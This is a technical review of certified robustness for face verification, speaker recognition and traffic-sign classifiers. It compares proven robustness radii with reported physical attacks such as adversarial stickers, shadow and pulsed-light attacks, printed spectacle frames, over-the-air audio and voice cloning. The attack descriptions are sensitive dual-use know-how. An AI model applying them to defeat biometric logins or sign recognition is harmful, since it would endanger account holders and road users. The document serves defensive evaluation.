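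Each enrolment also creates a new boundary between acceptance and rejection, because that boundary depends on the user's template. A developer can therefore test certificates only on sample users and has to assume that later users will resemble them. Open-set systems may also be easier to attack. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, found them more vulnerable than closed-set systems under several types of attack.

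A login also needs two separate guarantees: that a stranger's picture stays rejected after any small change, and that the genuine user's picture stays accepted. If the first fails, an impostor gets in, but if the second fails, the user usually just types a PIN. A single certified accuracy for both kinds of comparison could be high even if most of the failures involved strangers.

### A certificate for a pair of face photographs

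Paik and colleagues proved that a face verification system is certifiably robust if its embedding network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the embedding never moves further than the image does in ℓ2 distance. Image classifiers can use the same condition, but face systems compare angles, so they need a different proof, which can be reconstructed with school geometry.

Let f(x) be the embedding of a photograph x before the system scales it to length 1, and let m be the length of f(x). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle θ between f(x) and the user's template. The system accepts the photograph if θ is at most θ_τ, the angle whose cosine is the score threshold τ.

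If an attacker changes the picture by r, the tip of f(x) moves by at most r, so it stays inside a ball of radius r around its old position. The direction of the vector changes most when the new vector just grazes the edge of the ball, and the angle is then arcsin(r/m). The decision cannot change while this angle is smaller than the gap between θ and θ_τ. The certified radius is therefore

R = m sin|θ − θ_τ|,

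as long as the gap is at most 90°.

With a threshold of 0.6, the boundary lies at 53.1°. The table gives the radius for a stranger and for a genuine user, first with a long embedding and then with a short one.

| Photograph | Score | Angle to template | Gap to boundary | R if m = 2 | R if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.20 | 78.5° | 25.3° | 0.86 | 0.043 |
| Genuine user | 0.71 | 44.8° | 8.4° | 0.29 | 0.015 |

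On a colour face image of 112 by 112 pixels, a radius of 0.86 covers a shift of about one step on the 255-step scale in every pixel value. A radius of 0.043 covers a shift of about a twentieth of a step, which is too small to be of practical use.

The radius is proportional to m, as Paik and colleagues also found. It can never exceed m, because a change that large could shrink the embedding to zero, after which it could point in any direction. Multiplying every embedding by ten doesn't increase the radius, because the Lipschitz constant also rises tenfold.

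### Why ordinary face training gives tiny radii

When Paik and colleagues applied a training method to typical face recognition systems, the certified bound was very small, probably because standard face training compares only the directions of embeddings. Embeddings of length 0.1 and 2 that point the same way get the same training score, so training does not favor longer embeddings. A system could have good accuracy on unaltered photographs and a valid proof for every pair, but still have almost no protection.

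Paik and colleagues proposed a different training method that produces large bounds and tested it on what they call a proof-of-concept implementation. Their result is the most relevant so far for face logins because it certifies the decision a phone or bank actually makes.

The network has to be built for certification, as with image classifiers. In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) describe measuring the Lipschitz constant of an existing face recognition system as extremely time-consuming.

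Training a 1-Lipschitz network to copy an existing model's embeddings might preserve some of that model's knowledge. *LipSim* (2023) did this for general images, copying a model that predicts how similar two pictures look to people. Copying a face model would be harder in one respect, because two people's faces differ less than most pairs of everyday pictures do, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot magnify those differences.

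### Smoothing a match decision

Randomized smoothing can also certify verification. With the template held fixed, "accept" and "reject" are simply two classes, so the smoothing theorem applies directly.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses this approach for perceptual hashes, short fingerprints used to recognise copies of known images. The registered image is fixed, and the attacker may alter only the image submitted later, as at a login. With perceptual hashes, the attacker wants to avoid a match, so the paper certifies existing matches against alteration. The same mathematics can certify rejections, which matter more for a bank.

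Smoothing would affect genuine users too. A noisy picture of the right person often scores lower than a clean one, so the operator has to lower the threshold or accept more false rejections. Lowering the threshold lets in more strangers, so the operator would have to measure the false match rate again for the smoothed system.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) smooths the embedding instead of the decision by averaging the embeddings of many noisy copies of a picture. It proves a lower limit on the cosine between the altered picture's averaged embedding and the clean picture's original one. The limit is higher when noise changes the embedding less. If noisy copies of the clean picture have an average cosine of 0.9 with its original embedding, the cosine is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 for changes of up to 0.97σ.

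A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 is too low for a login, because it allows the embedding to turn by 60° and the stranger in the table is only 25.3° from being accepted. Keeping that stranger out requires a guaranteed cosine of about 0.904, so noisy copies with an average cosine of 0.9 give no certified radius. With an average of 0.98, the radius would be about 0.66σ. Xia and colleagues tested their method on general image encoders such as CLIP, and it is not yet known whether face embeddings can withstand noise that well.

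Double masking could in principle protect a login against patches. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists it among certified defences for faces, although its developers designed it for image classification. Rejections should be easy to certify, because covering part of a stranger's face rarely makes it match somebody else. Genuine users would have more trouble, because if a mask over the eyes causes a rejection that persists wherever the second mask goes, the procedure returns "reject" even when nobody has attacked the picture.

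### Certifying changes of pose, age and glasses

A change of pose or expression alters far more pixels than any of the radii above allow. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2023) addresses such changes with StyleGAN, a network that generates a realistic face from a list of 512 numbers. Moving the list in particular directions changes the face's pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. An attacker limited to these five attributes chooses five numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

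The smoothed system adds random noise to the five numbers, generates a face for each noisy version and averages the recognition model's answers. Each attribute i can have its own noise strength σᵢ, since a unit of age and a unit of smile aren't comparable. If the top identity has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer stays the same for all changes δ that satisfy

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

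This formula applies when the noise on each attribute is independent. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.33, so the pose alone could change by up to 2.33 times its noise strength, or the pose and the smile could each change by 1.64 times theirs. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions with stronger noise.

The proof assumes that the system has the numbers that generate the face. A camera supplies only a photograph, which a generator can usually reproduce only approximately. The certificate also covers only eyeglasses that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover an attacker's specially printed frames. The identities are fixed classes, so the task is identification. The method is more useful for helping developers find which attributes lead a model to misidentify faces than for protecting a login. Pérez and colleagues present it partly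 as a way to describe how a model represents identity.

Attackers can also use generators. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes faces generated so that a recognition model matches them to a target person, even though they have an attribute the target lacks, such as a different gender. When the attacker had full access to the model, at least 96% of the generated faces matched their targets in every setting tested. A small-norm certificate offers little protection against such faces because they are new images and need not be close to a photograph that the system would reject.

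*Adversarial Image Translation* (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for smaller edits. It applied randomized smoothing to face recognition models and compared the certified radii with the size of its own alterations. It found that the certificates might not protect against those alterations, but noted that this did not break the defence, which was designed for a different threat model.

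### The uncertified comparison

Most work on robust face recognition still relies on testing. The largest recent example is a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025). In one track, teams built detectors to tell clean pictures from altered ones. In the other, they trained recognition models to keep working on altered pictures.

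The organisers assumed a black-box attacker, so they created the attacks against ArcFace, a publicly available face model, and relied on the altered pictures also fooling the teams' models. Teams could train on pictures produced by ten attack methods. The private test set had 11,000 pairs of clean pictures, 100,000 negative pairs, 44,000 attacks meant to stop the system recognising someone, and 220,000 attacks meant to impersonate someone.

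The final test used four methods:

- corrupting the most significant bits of pixel values
- drawing a grid of black lines over the face
- an attack that follows the model's slope on several scaled-down versions of the picture
- an attack that adds noise in small patches

Certificates based on the ℓ2 norm would give no guarantee against the black grid, so the competition covers some attacks that proofs currently miss. It also has enough negative pairs to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which would correspond to about ten false matches.

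The organisers fixed the attacks in advance rather than adapting them to the submitted models, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who studies the winning model. They also describe all four attack methods as unseen, but the patch attack, PI-FGSM, appears in their list of training attacks.

### Certified speaker identification

In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues introduced what they believe are the first certificates for speaker recognition. The system averages the embeddings of several recordings from each enrolled speaker into a voiceprint c. For a new recording x, it averages the embeddings of many noisy copies into g(x) and picks the nearest voiceprint.

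Let c₁ be the nearest voiceprint and c₂ the second-nearest. The certificate uses the number

φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖),

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. φ always lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds ½ when g(x) is closer to c₁ than to c₂. It takes the place of the share of votes in ordinary smoothing, and the radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(φ).

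Suppose g(x) scores 0.7 against the right voiceprint and 0.3 against the runner-up, and the cosine between the two voiceprints is 0.2. Then φ is about 0.66. With σ = 0.01, the default in the experiments, R is about 0.004.

A change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.004 is very small. A three-second recording at 16,000 samples a second contains 48,000 samples, each normally between −1 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, it alters each sample by about 0.00002, or 0.6 of the smallest step in 16-bit audio.

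The formula keeps the radius R low. Even if g(x) exactly matches the right voiceprint and the runner-up is at right angles to it, R is only 1.05σ. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies can reach 3.8σ, and Korzh and colleagues report that it gave larger radii in their tests. They argue that their method may suit embedding systems better because it doesn't require class probabilities.

### Results on celebrity voices

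The experiments used VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two large collections of celebrity speech. By default, Korzh and colleagues enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each, then tested recordings from 118 of them. They used two existing networks, and smoothing made both worse at telling speakers apart, even without an attack. The table uses the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine users.

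| Network | Clean accuracy in identification | Equal error rate | Equal error rate after smoothing | Computing time for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 95.0% | 0.34% | 0.89% | about 120 seconds |
| Pyannote | 88.3% | 1.17% | 1.40% | about 30 seconds |

At the default noise strength, the published certified-accuracy curves reach radii of only a few thousandths. Stronger noise extends the curves to larger radii but lowers accuracy. Longer recordings and more enrolment recordings improve the results at first, then make little difference. The method improved only marginally on an earlier one for smoothed embeddings.

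Accuracy under actual attacks was much better than certified accuracy, though Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks exist.

Certified accuracy also fell as the number of enrolled speakers rose from 118 to 1,118 and then to more than 7,000. With more voices in the database, the second-best match tends to be closer to the best one. In an office that identifies staff by voice, enrolling a new colleague could therefore shrink the certificates of people already enrolled.

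Enrolling more speakers also weakens the guarantee, because the method has to estimate the distance to every voiceprint and each estimate may be wrong with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the total chance of error as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers. With the default α of 0.001, this comes to 11% for 118 speakers, 67% for 1,118 and more than 99.9% for 7,363. These are cautious upper limits, and the true error rates are probably far lower, but a certificate that may be wrong 67% of the time guarantees little. Dividing α by the number of estimates would bring the limit back to about 0.1% and require only about twice as many noisy copies for the same precision.

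The formula can also overstate the radius when there are more than two speakers, because the second-nearest voiceprint doesn't always have the nearest boundary. For example, if g(x) points in the direction 0° and three voiceprints lie at 6°, 26° and −34°, the second-nearest is at 26°, and its boundary with the nearest voiceprint is at 16°. But the boundary between the nearest voiceprint and the one at −34° is at −14°, which is closer to g(x). Computing φ for every voiceprint except the nearest and using the smallest value would fix this with almost no extra computation. The effect on the published results is probably small, since voiceprints with hundreds of dimensions tend to be at similar distances from one another.

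### The missing certificate for voice logins

Korzh and colleagues state that their method "cannot be applied to ASV certification". Automatic speaker verification (ASV) is the task that most voice logins perform. It compares a speaker with only one voiceprint, so there is no runner-up to supply the c₂ that the formula requires. The certified accuracies above therefore don't measure how hard it is to impersonate a bank's customers.

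Certifying voice verification is possible, though. *Double Down on Defense* smooths the accept-or-reject decision for images, and the same method should work equally well for sound. If 99% of noisy copies of a stranger's recording were rejected at σ = 0.01, the certified radius would be 0.023. Somebody would still have to test how many genuine users such a system rejects.

If the same customer says the same words again, the new recording needs its own certificate, and the certified radius may be smaller or zero. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates also don't cover cloned voices.

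### What a radius means for sound

An ℓ2 radius for an image is easy to interpret because pixel values have a fixed range, but sound recordings have no standard scale. Doubling the volume doubles every number in the recording, so a change of a given size becomes half as large relative to the sound.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, recommend reporting the radius relative to the recording, in decibels:

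20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / R).

With σ = 0.0025, a network that recognises spoken keywords and another that recognises environmental sounds both had a median certified radius of 0.007996. This radius corresponds to 83.98 dB for the keywords but 90.97 dB for the environmental sounds. A higher decibel figure means a quieter change, and thus a weaker guarantee.

The difference comes from the length of the clips. Park and colleagues scaled all recordings to the same average loudness, but the keyword clips last one second and the environmental clips last five. Having five times as many samples at the same loudness raises the figure by 7 dB. At 84 dB, the largest permitted change has an ℓ2 norm about 1/16,000 of the recording's.

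The median radius is the same on both datasets because it reached the maximum possible value on each. With 10,000 noisy copies of each clip and a permitted failure level of 0.1%, no radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.007996. Reaching that limit means that, for the typical clip, the network gave the same answer on all 10,000 copies. The median therefore reflects how many samples Park and colleagues took more than how robust the networks are.

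Larger radii seem possible. Raising σ from 0.0025 to 0.02 increased the median radius eightfold, to 0.064. The share of clips classified correctly with a nonzero radius barely changed for keywords, from 92.25% to 92.10%, and fell from 68.7% to 65.5% for environmental sounds. However, recognizing keywords is easier than telling a thousand voices apart, so speaker recognition may lose more accuracy at the same noise level.

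### Noise on sound features

Many audio networks take log-mel features as input instead of the raw waveform. To compute them, the software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, measures the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands and takes the logarithm. A developer can add the smoothing noise to these features instead of the waveform, and the smoothing theorem still holds. But it then guarantees only that the answer survives small changes to the features, not small changes an attacker makes to the sound.

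Because of the logarithm, a radius for the waveform doesn't convert into a radius for the features, or the reverse. Suppose an attacker adds 0.0001 units of energy to a frequency band. If the band already contains 1 unit, its natural logarithm rises by about 0.0001. If the band is nearly silent, with 0.00000001 units, the logarithm rises by about 9.2. Features also don't correspond to a single recording, because different waveforms can produce the same features.

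For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of clips with noise on the features and 65.5% with noise on the waveform. Comparing these percentages can mislead, because the feature certificate is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who adds a quiet sound. The waveform certificate is more relevant for a voice login, particularly if an attacker can inject a digital recording.

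Certification results also depend on processing after the noise is added. Some software clips every sample to the range from −1 to 1. When Park and colleagues did this after adding noise, the share of keyword recordings with a certificate fell from 92% to 80%, and the total change to the recording was 272 times as large as the noise. Most of that change must have come from clipping the signal itself, because their loudness scaling pushes many samples beyond 1. The certificate remains valid, but only for the classifier together with the clipping step, so it doesn't apply if a product runs the same classifier without that step.

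### Certificates at the false match rates of real products

The strictest common limit for logins allows 1 false match in 10,000. A certified accuracy of 60% is a good result for road signs, but it would be far too low for logins if it meant that 40% of strangers' attempts had no certificate. Published work on faces and voices appears to include no certified results at the 1 in 10,000 limit or any other fixed false match rate. Even without an attack, the smoothed ECAPA-TDNN network has an equal error rate of 0.89%, which is 89 times the limit.

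The calculation would be simple for a 1-Lipschitz face network. The operator picks the threshold that gives 1 false match in 10,000 on unaltered photographs, say 0.6. The system then accepts a photograph only if every photograph within distance r of it would also score at least 0.6. If an attacker alters a random stranger's photograph by up to r, the system can accept it only if the original already scored at least 0.6, which happens at most 1 time in 10,000.

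Certification makes the system reject more genuine users. If the certified radius r is a fifth of the embedding's length, the embedding can turn by up to 11.5°, so the system must require a score of about 0.75 instead of 0.6. It then rejects a genuine user who scores 0.71. The most informative result for a bank would therefore be the false rejection rate at several radii, with the false match rate fixed.

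Smoothed systems would also need a lower chance of issuing a false certificate. The usual 0.1% is ten times the false match limit. A false certificate doesn't let anybody in by itself, but it does remove the guarantee, so its probability should be no higher than the false match limit the guarantee is meant to protect.

Such a test is computationally feasible. The FIDO Alliance's stricter accuracy tests use only 245 people, and each recording's smoothed embedding can be computed once and then compared with everyone else's template. At the 30 seconds per recording that Korzh and colleagues needed for Pyannote, processing one recording from each person would take about two hours.

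## Physical attack experiments compared with certified radii

In controlled experiments, stickers, shadows, flickering lamps and sounds from a loudspeaker have fooled research models. Norm-based certificates cover almost none of these changes. On a small sign image, a modest sticker or shadow is about 7 to 14 times as large as a typical certified radius, and the gap is even wider for voices. These certificates cannot cover fake signs, masks or cloned voices at any useful radius, because there is no unaltered original nearby to protect.

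### Stickers and printed borders

In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues credit Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of how well traffic-sign classifiers withstand physical attack. In 2018, Eykholt's team misled the classifier by putting printed black and white stickers on signs. They designed the stickers to keep working as the viewpoint changed. Researchers still use their method, RP2, as a standard sticker attack. Its weakness is that the stickers tend to cover the digits or symbols, where drivers look.

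Ji and colleagues avoided this by altering only a thin band around the sign's edge, in colours close to the originals. The band covered less than 10% of the picture on average. When they applied it digitally with full knowledge of the target network, their highest success rate against each of four networks was between 80% and 92%. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15 degrees to either side. The altered prints succeeded 78.3% of the time against the network they were designed to fool and 43.3% to 51.7% of the time against the three others. All four networks read the unaltered prints correctly.

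These are strong results for such a subtle change, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had transferred best to other networks, and they cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it, so no detector had to find the sign. Success also fell with distance. A sign printed across an A4 page at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a real 60 cm sign at 4 metres, and a car should first recognise a sign from much farther away than that.

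The patch certificates described earlier also do not apply to the band, because they require a compact sticker that one mask can cover. Any mask that covers a ring around the whole sign also hides the sign.

### Shadows and projected light

An attacker can also change the light that falls on a sign without altering the sign itself. In a shadow attack, a dark polygon falls across part of the sign. A natural-light attack brightens part of it, as sunlight, headlights or a reflection might. Researchers usually test both by editing photographs, with limits meant to keep the result physically possible.

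Some light attacks are invisible to people. Many cameras read a picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see leaves stripes in the picture. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with such a lamp and made an ImageNet classifier output the label they chose up to 84% of the time. Other researchers have since used flickering light against face recognition.

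Light-based attacks appeal to attackers because they leave no trace and can be switched off. But Ji and colleagues point out that projectors and special lamps are expensive and need the right surrounding light. A sticker costs almost nothing and works until somebody removes it.

### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted the picture before it reached any classifier. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them so that bright and dark areas both stay visible. HDR works only if the light stays steady during the sequence. When a rapidly pulsing lamp points at the camera, some exposures catch more of its light than others, and the merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

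They first tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, with the lamp 2 metres away. As a control, they used a steady light that was equally bright at the camera. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames under pulsed light were at least 80% darker than under the steady light. On a Wyze security camera, about a third were. The Wyze also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials, but never under the control lights. Most of the other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places.

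Merging exposures may not fully explain the darkening. Images from one camera without HDR also darkened by at least half in 27% of frames, although they rarely darkened by 80%.

In simulation, the attack was strongest at night, at close range and with the lamp aimed straight at the camera. It weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. In simulated daylight, the attack changed brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest range.

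The last test used a parked car with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software. The lamp stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and OpenPilot's display showed neither its planned path nor its warning that the path was blocked. The speed-limit sign became about twice as bright in the image, and its measured contrast with the background rose in every frame, although glare obscured parts of the scene. Domeke and colleagues did not test whether any sign-recognition system missed or misread the sign, so their work is evidence that the lamp disturbs the camera image, but not yet that it causes sign-reading failures.

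They also tested a defence that discards an exposure if its brightness differs too much from the expected value. In simulation, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. However, the simulation only corrupted the longest of three exposures. The unoptimised prototype also added 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera running at 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. Still, this kind of check addresses the cause of the problem, which a classifier's certificate cannot do.

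### Ten defences against light, shadows and stickers

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared ten defences on German signs from GTSRB and American signs from LISA. They used four network designs and three attacks: light, shadow and RP2 stickers. One defence added random noise at test time, as in randomized smoothing. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a defence and then with this noise.

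| Signs and network | No attack | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 92.4 | 75.8 → 68.9 | 61.4 → 49.6 | 50.4 → 50.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 95.4 | 73.8 → 71.1 | 56.7 → 51.2 | 55.3 → 54.6 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5 → 99.4 | 75.6 → 72.7 | 71.1 → 69.4 | 66.9 → 60.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 98.5 | 71.1 → 72.8 | 68.1 → 71.7 | 58.9 → 52.3 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3 → 27.6 | 48.4 → 22.7 | 61.6 → 0.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 |
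| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6 → 98.5 | 42.3 → 33.5 | 58.4 → 51.9 | 56.8 → 60.2 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7 → 98.6 | 40.8 → 42.5 | 60.5 → 58.0 | 53.0 → 52.7 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 → 97.7 | 43.3 → 43.4 | 60.2 → 69.8 | 43.6 → 43.4 |

Noise lowered accuracy in 16 of the 24 results under attack, and in all eight on unaltered signs. These results are not a fair test of randomized smoothing, because the networks were not trained for noise. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) describes robustness to such noise as the main requirement for smoothing to work, and its models had extra training for that reason. A network trained without noise often gives poor answers on noisy copies, and taking a vote among those answers doesn't correct the errors.

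ResNet-18's collapse on LISA seems peculiar to that one run. With noise, the network correctly classified only 27.6% of unaltered signs but 51.7% of signs with stickers. Either the two sets of images differ in more than the stickers, or something went wrong.

A separate defence in the comparison added noise and blur during training but not at test time. It lowered accuracy in 15 of the 24 attack results. No experiment in this study combined noisy training with noisy testing, which a smoothed classifier needs, so it remains open how well such a classifier would read signs under these attacks.

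LAMDA, MohajerAnsari and colleagues' own defence, did best. An AI model first describes each type of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign". During training, the sign network learns to place its internal representation of a picture close to the matching description, and to treat signs with similar names as related. The network uses the descriptions only during training, so it runs as fast as before. LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 attack results, by up to 13.2 percentage points. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, accuracy under shadows rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. When the team replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows fell below that of the undefended network, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter.

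Other groups should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. All four networks reportedly improved from between 96.0% and 99.5% to 99.99% on unaltered GTSRB signs, which is suspiciously uniform. The team also created the attacks against two other networks and reused them unchanged. An attacker who designed them for the defended network would probably do better.

The team also attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with LAMDA. This is encouraging, but all 16 cases come from one sign and four photographs.

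### Patterned glasses and sound played over the air

The best-known physical attack on face recognition is the printed spectacle frame that Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016. They favoured colours that a printer can reproduce, so that the printed frames would match the design on camera. A wearer can put the frames on just before a login and take them off afterwards, and they attract less attention than a mask.

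Attacks on voice logins have to work after the audio has been played through a loudspeaker, crossed a room and been picked up by a microphone. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) distinguishes these over-the-air attacks from "over-the-line" attacks, in which the altered recording goes straight into the system. Playing the audio aloud can weaken an attack considerably. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one that succeeded 98% of the time in digital simulation but only 50% of the time when played aloud.

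Later experiments did better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*, played altered celebrity recordings through three loudspeakers into three phones 30 cm away in a soundproof studio. They attacked four speaker-verification networks, first with full knowledge of the network and then with recordings designed only against the other three. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

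| Network attacked | Success with full knowledge | Success when designed against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 17–32% | 68–84% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 99.7–100% | 46–54% |
| ResNetSE34V2 | 99.6–100% | 50–58% |
| X-vector | 98.7–100% | 56–72% |

RawNet3's low figures in the first column don't show that it is robust, because Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same small number of steps and RawNet3 needed more. Recordings designed against the other three networks fooled it far more often.

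Detecting the loudspeaker may be the best protection in this experiment. A detector trained only on genuine, live recordings separated them from the played-back attacks with an error rate of about 3%. The error rate rose to about 34% when the genuine recordings were also played through a loudspeaker, so the detector was mostly picking up the playback rather than the adversarial change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, had already found a way to weaken that protection. The attacker reads the words the system requests live, while a nearby laptop plays a sound designed to mislead the system. They tested this with three volunteers in a meeting room, with the microphone 1.7 metres from the speaker. The system identified the volunteer as the target every time. Random noise with the same peak level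 never worked, so the effect came from the sound's design, not its loudness.

The 100% success rate applies only to the check of the speaker's identity. A separate check for played-back audio let about 68% of the attacks through, so the whole system would have stopped roughly a third of them. The identity check also used a lenient threshold that accepted 1.36% of ordinary strangers, 136 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that applies to many products. A stricter threshold would make the attack harder, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

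### The size of physical changes to images

This comparison of the attacks with certificates uses the earlier 32 by 32 pixel colour image, with values from 0 to 1, and assumes that the sign fills it. A 5 by 5 patch covers 75 values. If it changes each one by 0.5, its ℓ2 norm is 0.5 × √75, or 4.33. A shadow that darkens half the image by 0.2 changes 1,536 values and has a norm of 0.2 × √1,536, or 7.84. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of only 0.58 when 99% of the noisy copies agree.

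The next table adds the two bars from the 35 mph sign and a doubling of brightness, similar to what pulsed light did to the speed-limit sign. The last column gives the strongest version of each change that fits within the radius.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 norm | Multiple of 0.58 | Largest change per value within 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 patch, each value changed by 0.5 | 4.33 | 7.5 | 17 steps of 255 |
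| Half the image darkened by 0.2 | 7.84 | 13.5 | 3.8 steps |
| Bars over 19% of the image, each value changed by 0.5 | 12.1 | 21 | 6.1 steps |
| Whole image brightened from 0.3 to 0.6 | 16.6 | 29 | 2.7 steps |

A sticker that changes pixel values by 17 steps would look like a faint tint, and a shadow that changes them by 3.8 steps would be practically invisible. An attacker who stayed within the certified radius would have to give up most of what makes these attacks work outdoors, where glare, dirt and the camera cause larger changes than the radius allows.

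Certifying against these attacks would take too much noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius is at most 3.8σ, so covering the patch would require σ of at least 1.14 and covering the shadow at least 2.06, although the range from black to white is only 1. A classifier might still recognise a sign's colour and outline through such noise, but probably not the number on it.

Higher resolution doesn't help much either. A sticker covering the same share of a 224 by 224 image has a norm seven times as large, about 30, which is ten times the largest radius in the ImageNet results given earlier. Developers can use stronger noise on larger images, but even with seven times the noise, the sticker's norm is still 7.5 times the certified radius.

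Measurements of real attack images support the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues report that their edge band changed the values of a 128 by 128 image by 6.3 steps on average. Since the change is confined to about a tenth of the picture, its norm must be at least 17. Scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 4.3, almost the same as the norm of the 5 by 5 patch. The size of a change is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since a shadow attack in the same comparison changed the values three times as much on average but had a similar success rate.

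Suppose that patterned glasses cover a twentieth of a 112 by 112 face photograph and change each value there by 0.3. The change has a norm of 13, which is 15 times the certified radius of 0.86 in the more favourable of the two worked examples for a face login.

Certificates for particular transformations fit some of these changes better. Smoothing over brightness can cover a uniform change much larger than 2.7 steps. But a shadow darkens only part of a sign, and the attacker chooses which part. A proof would have to cover every possible outline of the shadow and every degree of darkness.

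### The level of sound attacks

Park and colleagues' audio certificates can be compared with Zhang and colleagues' attacks in decibels. A certificate at 84 dB covers disturbances of up to about 1/16,000 of the recording's amplitude. In Zhang and colleagues' digital tests, the disturbance was between 17 and 24 dB below the speech, or about 1/7 to 1/15 of its amplitude. That is about 1,000 to 2,400 times the certified limit. Zhang and colleagues give no level for their meeting-room test, but they allowed a stronger disturbance there.

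With the strongest noise that Park and colleagues tried, the median certificate reached 66 dB, or 2,000 to 1. The attacks are still 130 to 290 times too strong for that certificate to cover. The comparison also favours the certificates, because they are for recognising keywords, which is easier than telling speakers apart.

Covering the quieter of Zhang and colleagues' disturbances would again require more noise. A one-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has an ℓ2 norm of about 126 times its average amplitude. The radius must be a fifteenth of that norm, or 8.3 times the average amplitude. Since the radius is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be 2.6 times the average amplitude of the speech, so the noise would drown out the voice. For a four-second recording, the noise would have to be twice as strong.

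Attacks on the digital path can be much quieter. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes an attack that made a speaker-identification network wrong 99.2% of the time, using changes up to 57.2 dB below the speech, too faint for people to notice. These changes are still 22 times the limit covered by the 84 dB certificate and nearly three times the limit covered by the 66 dB one.

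### Attacks without a clean original

All the attacks so far alter an original input, such as the sign without its sticker or the attacker's own voice without the added sound. A certificate can stop the attack if the system handles the original correctly and the altered version lies within the certified radius. Other attacks have no such original.

If someone puts up a fake speed-limit sign that shows 80, the classifier should read it as 80, and a certificate would correctly prove that small changes to the picture don't affect this answer. The mistake is trusting the sign. A map or a record of where signs should be might reveal the fake, but the picture itself can look normal.

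Masks and cloned voices both succeed by resembling the victim. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack on speaker verification that clones a voice to produce the phrase that activates a device. Before neural networks could imitate speech, early research on fooling speaker verification used professional impersonators, who altered no recording. Wang and colleagues treat impersonation, replayed recordings, voice conversion and synthetic speech as threats separate from adversarial changes.

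The cloned voice is much too far from the attacker's natural voice to be usefully treated as an altered version of it. Two unrelated recordings of equal loudness differ by about √2 times the norm of either one, so the change is larger than the recording itself (a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB).

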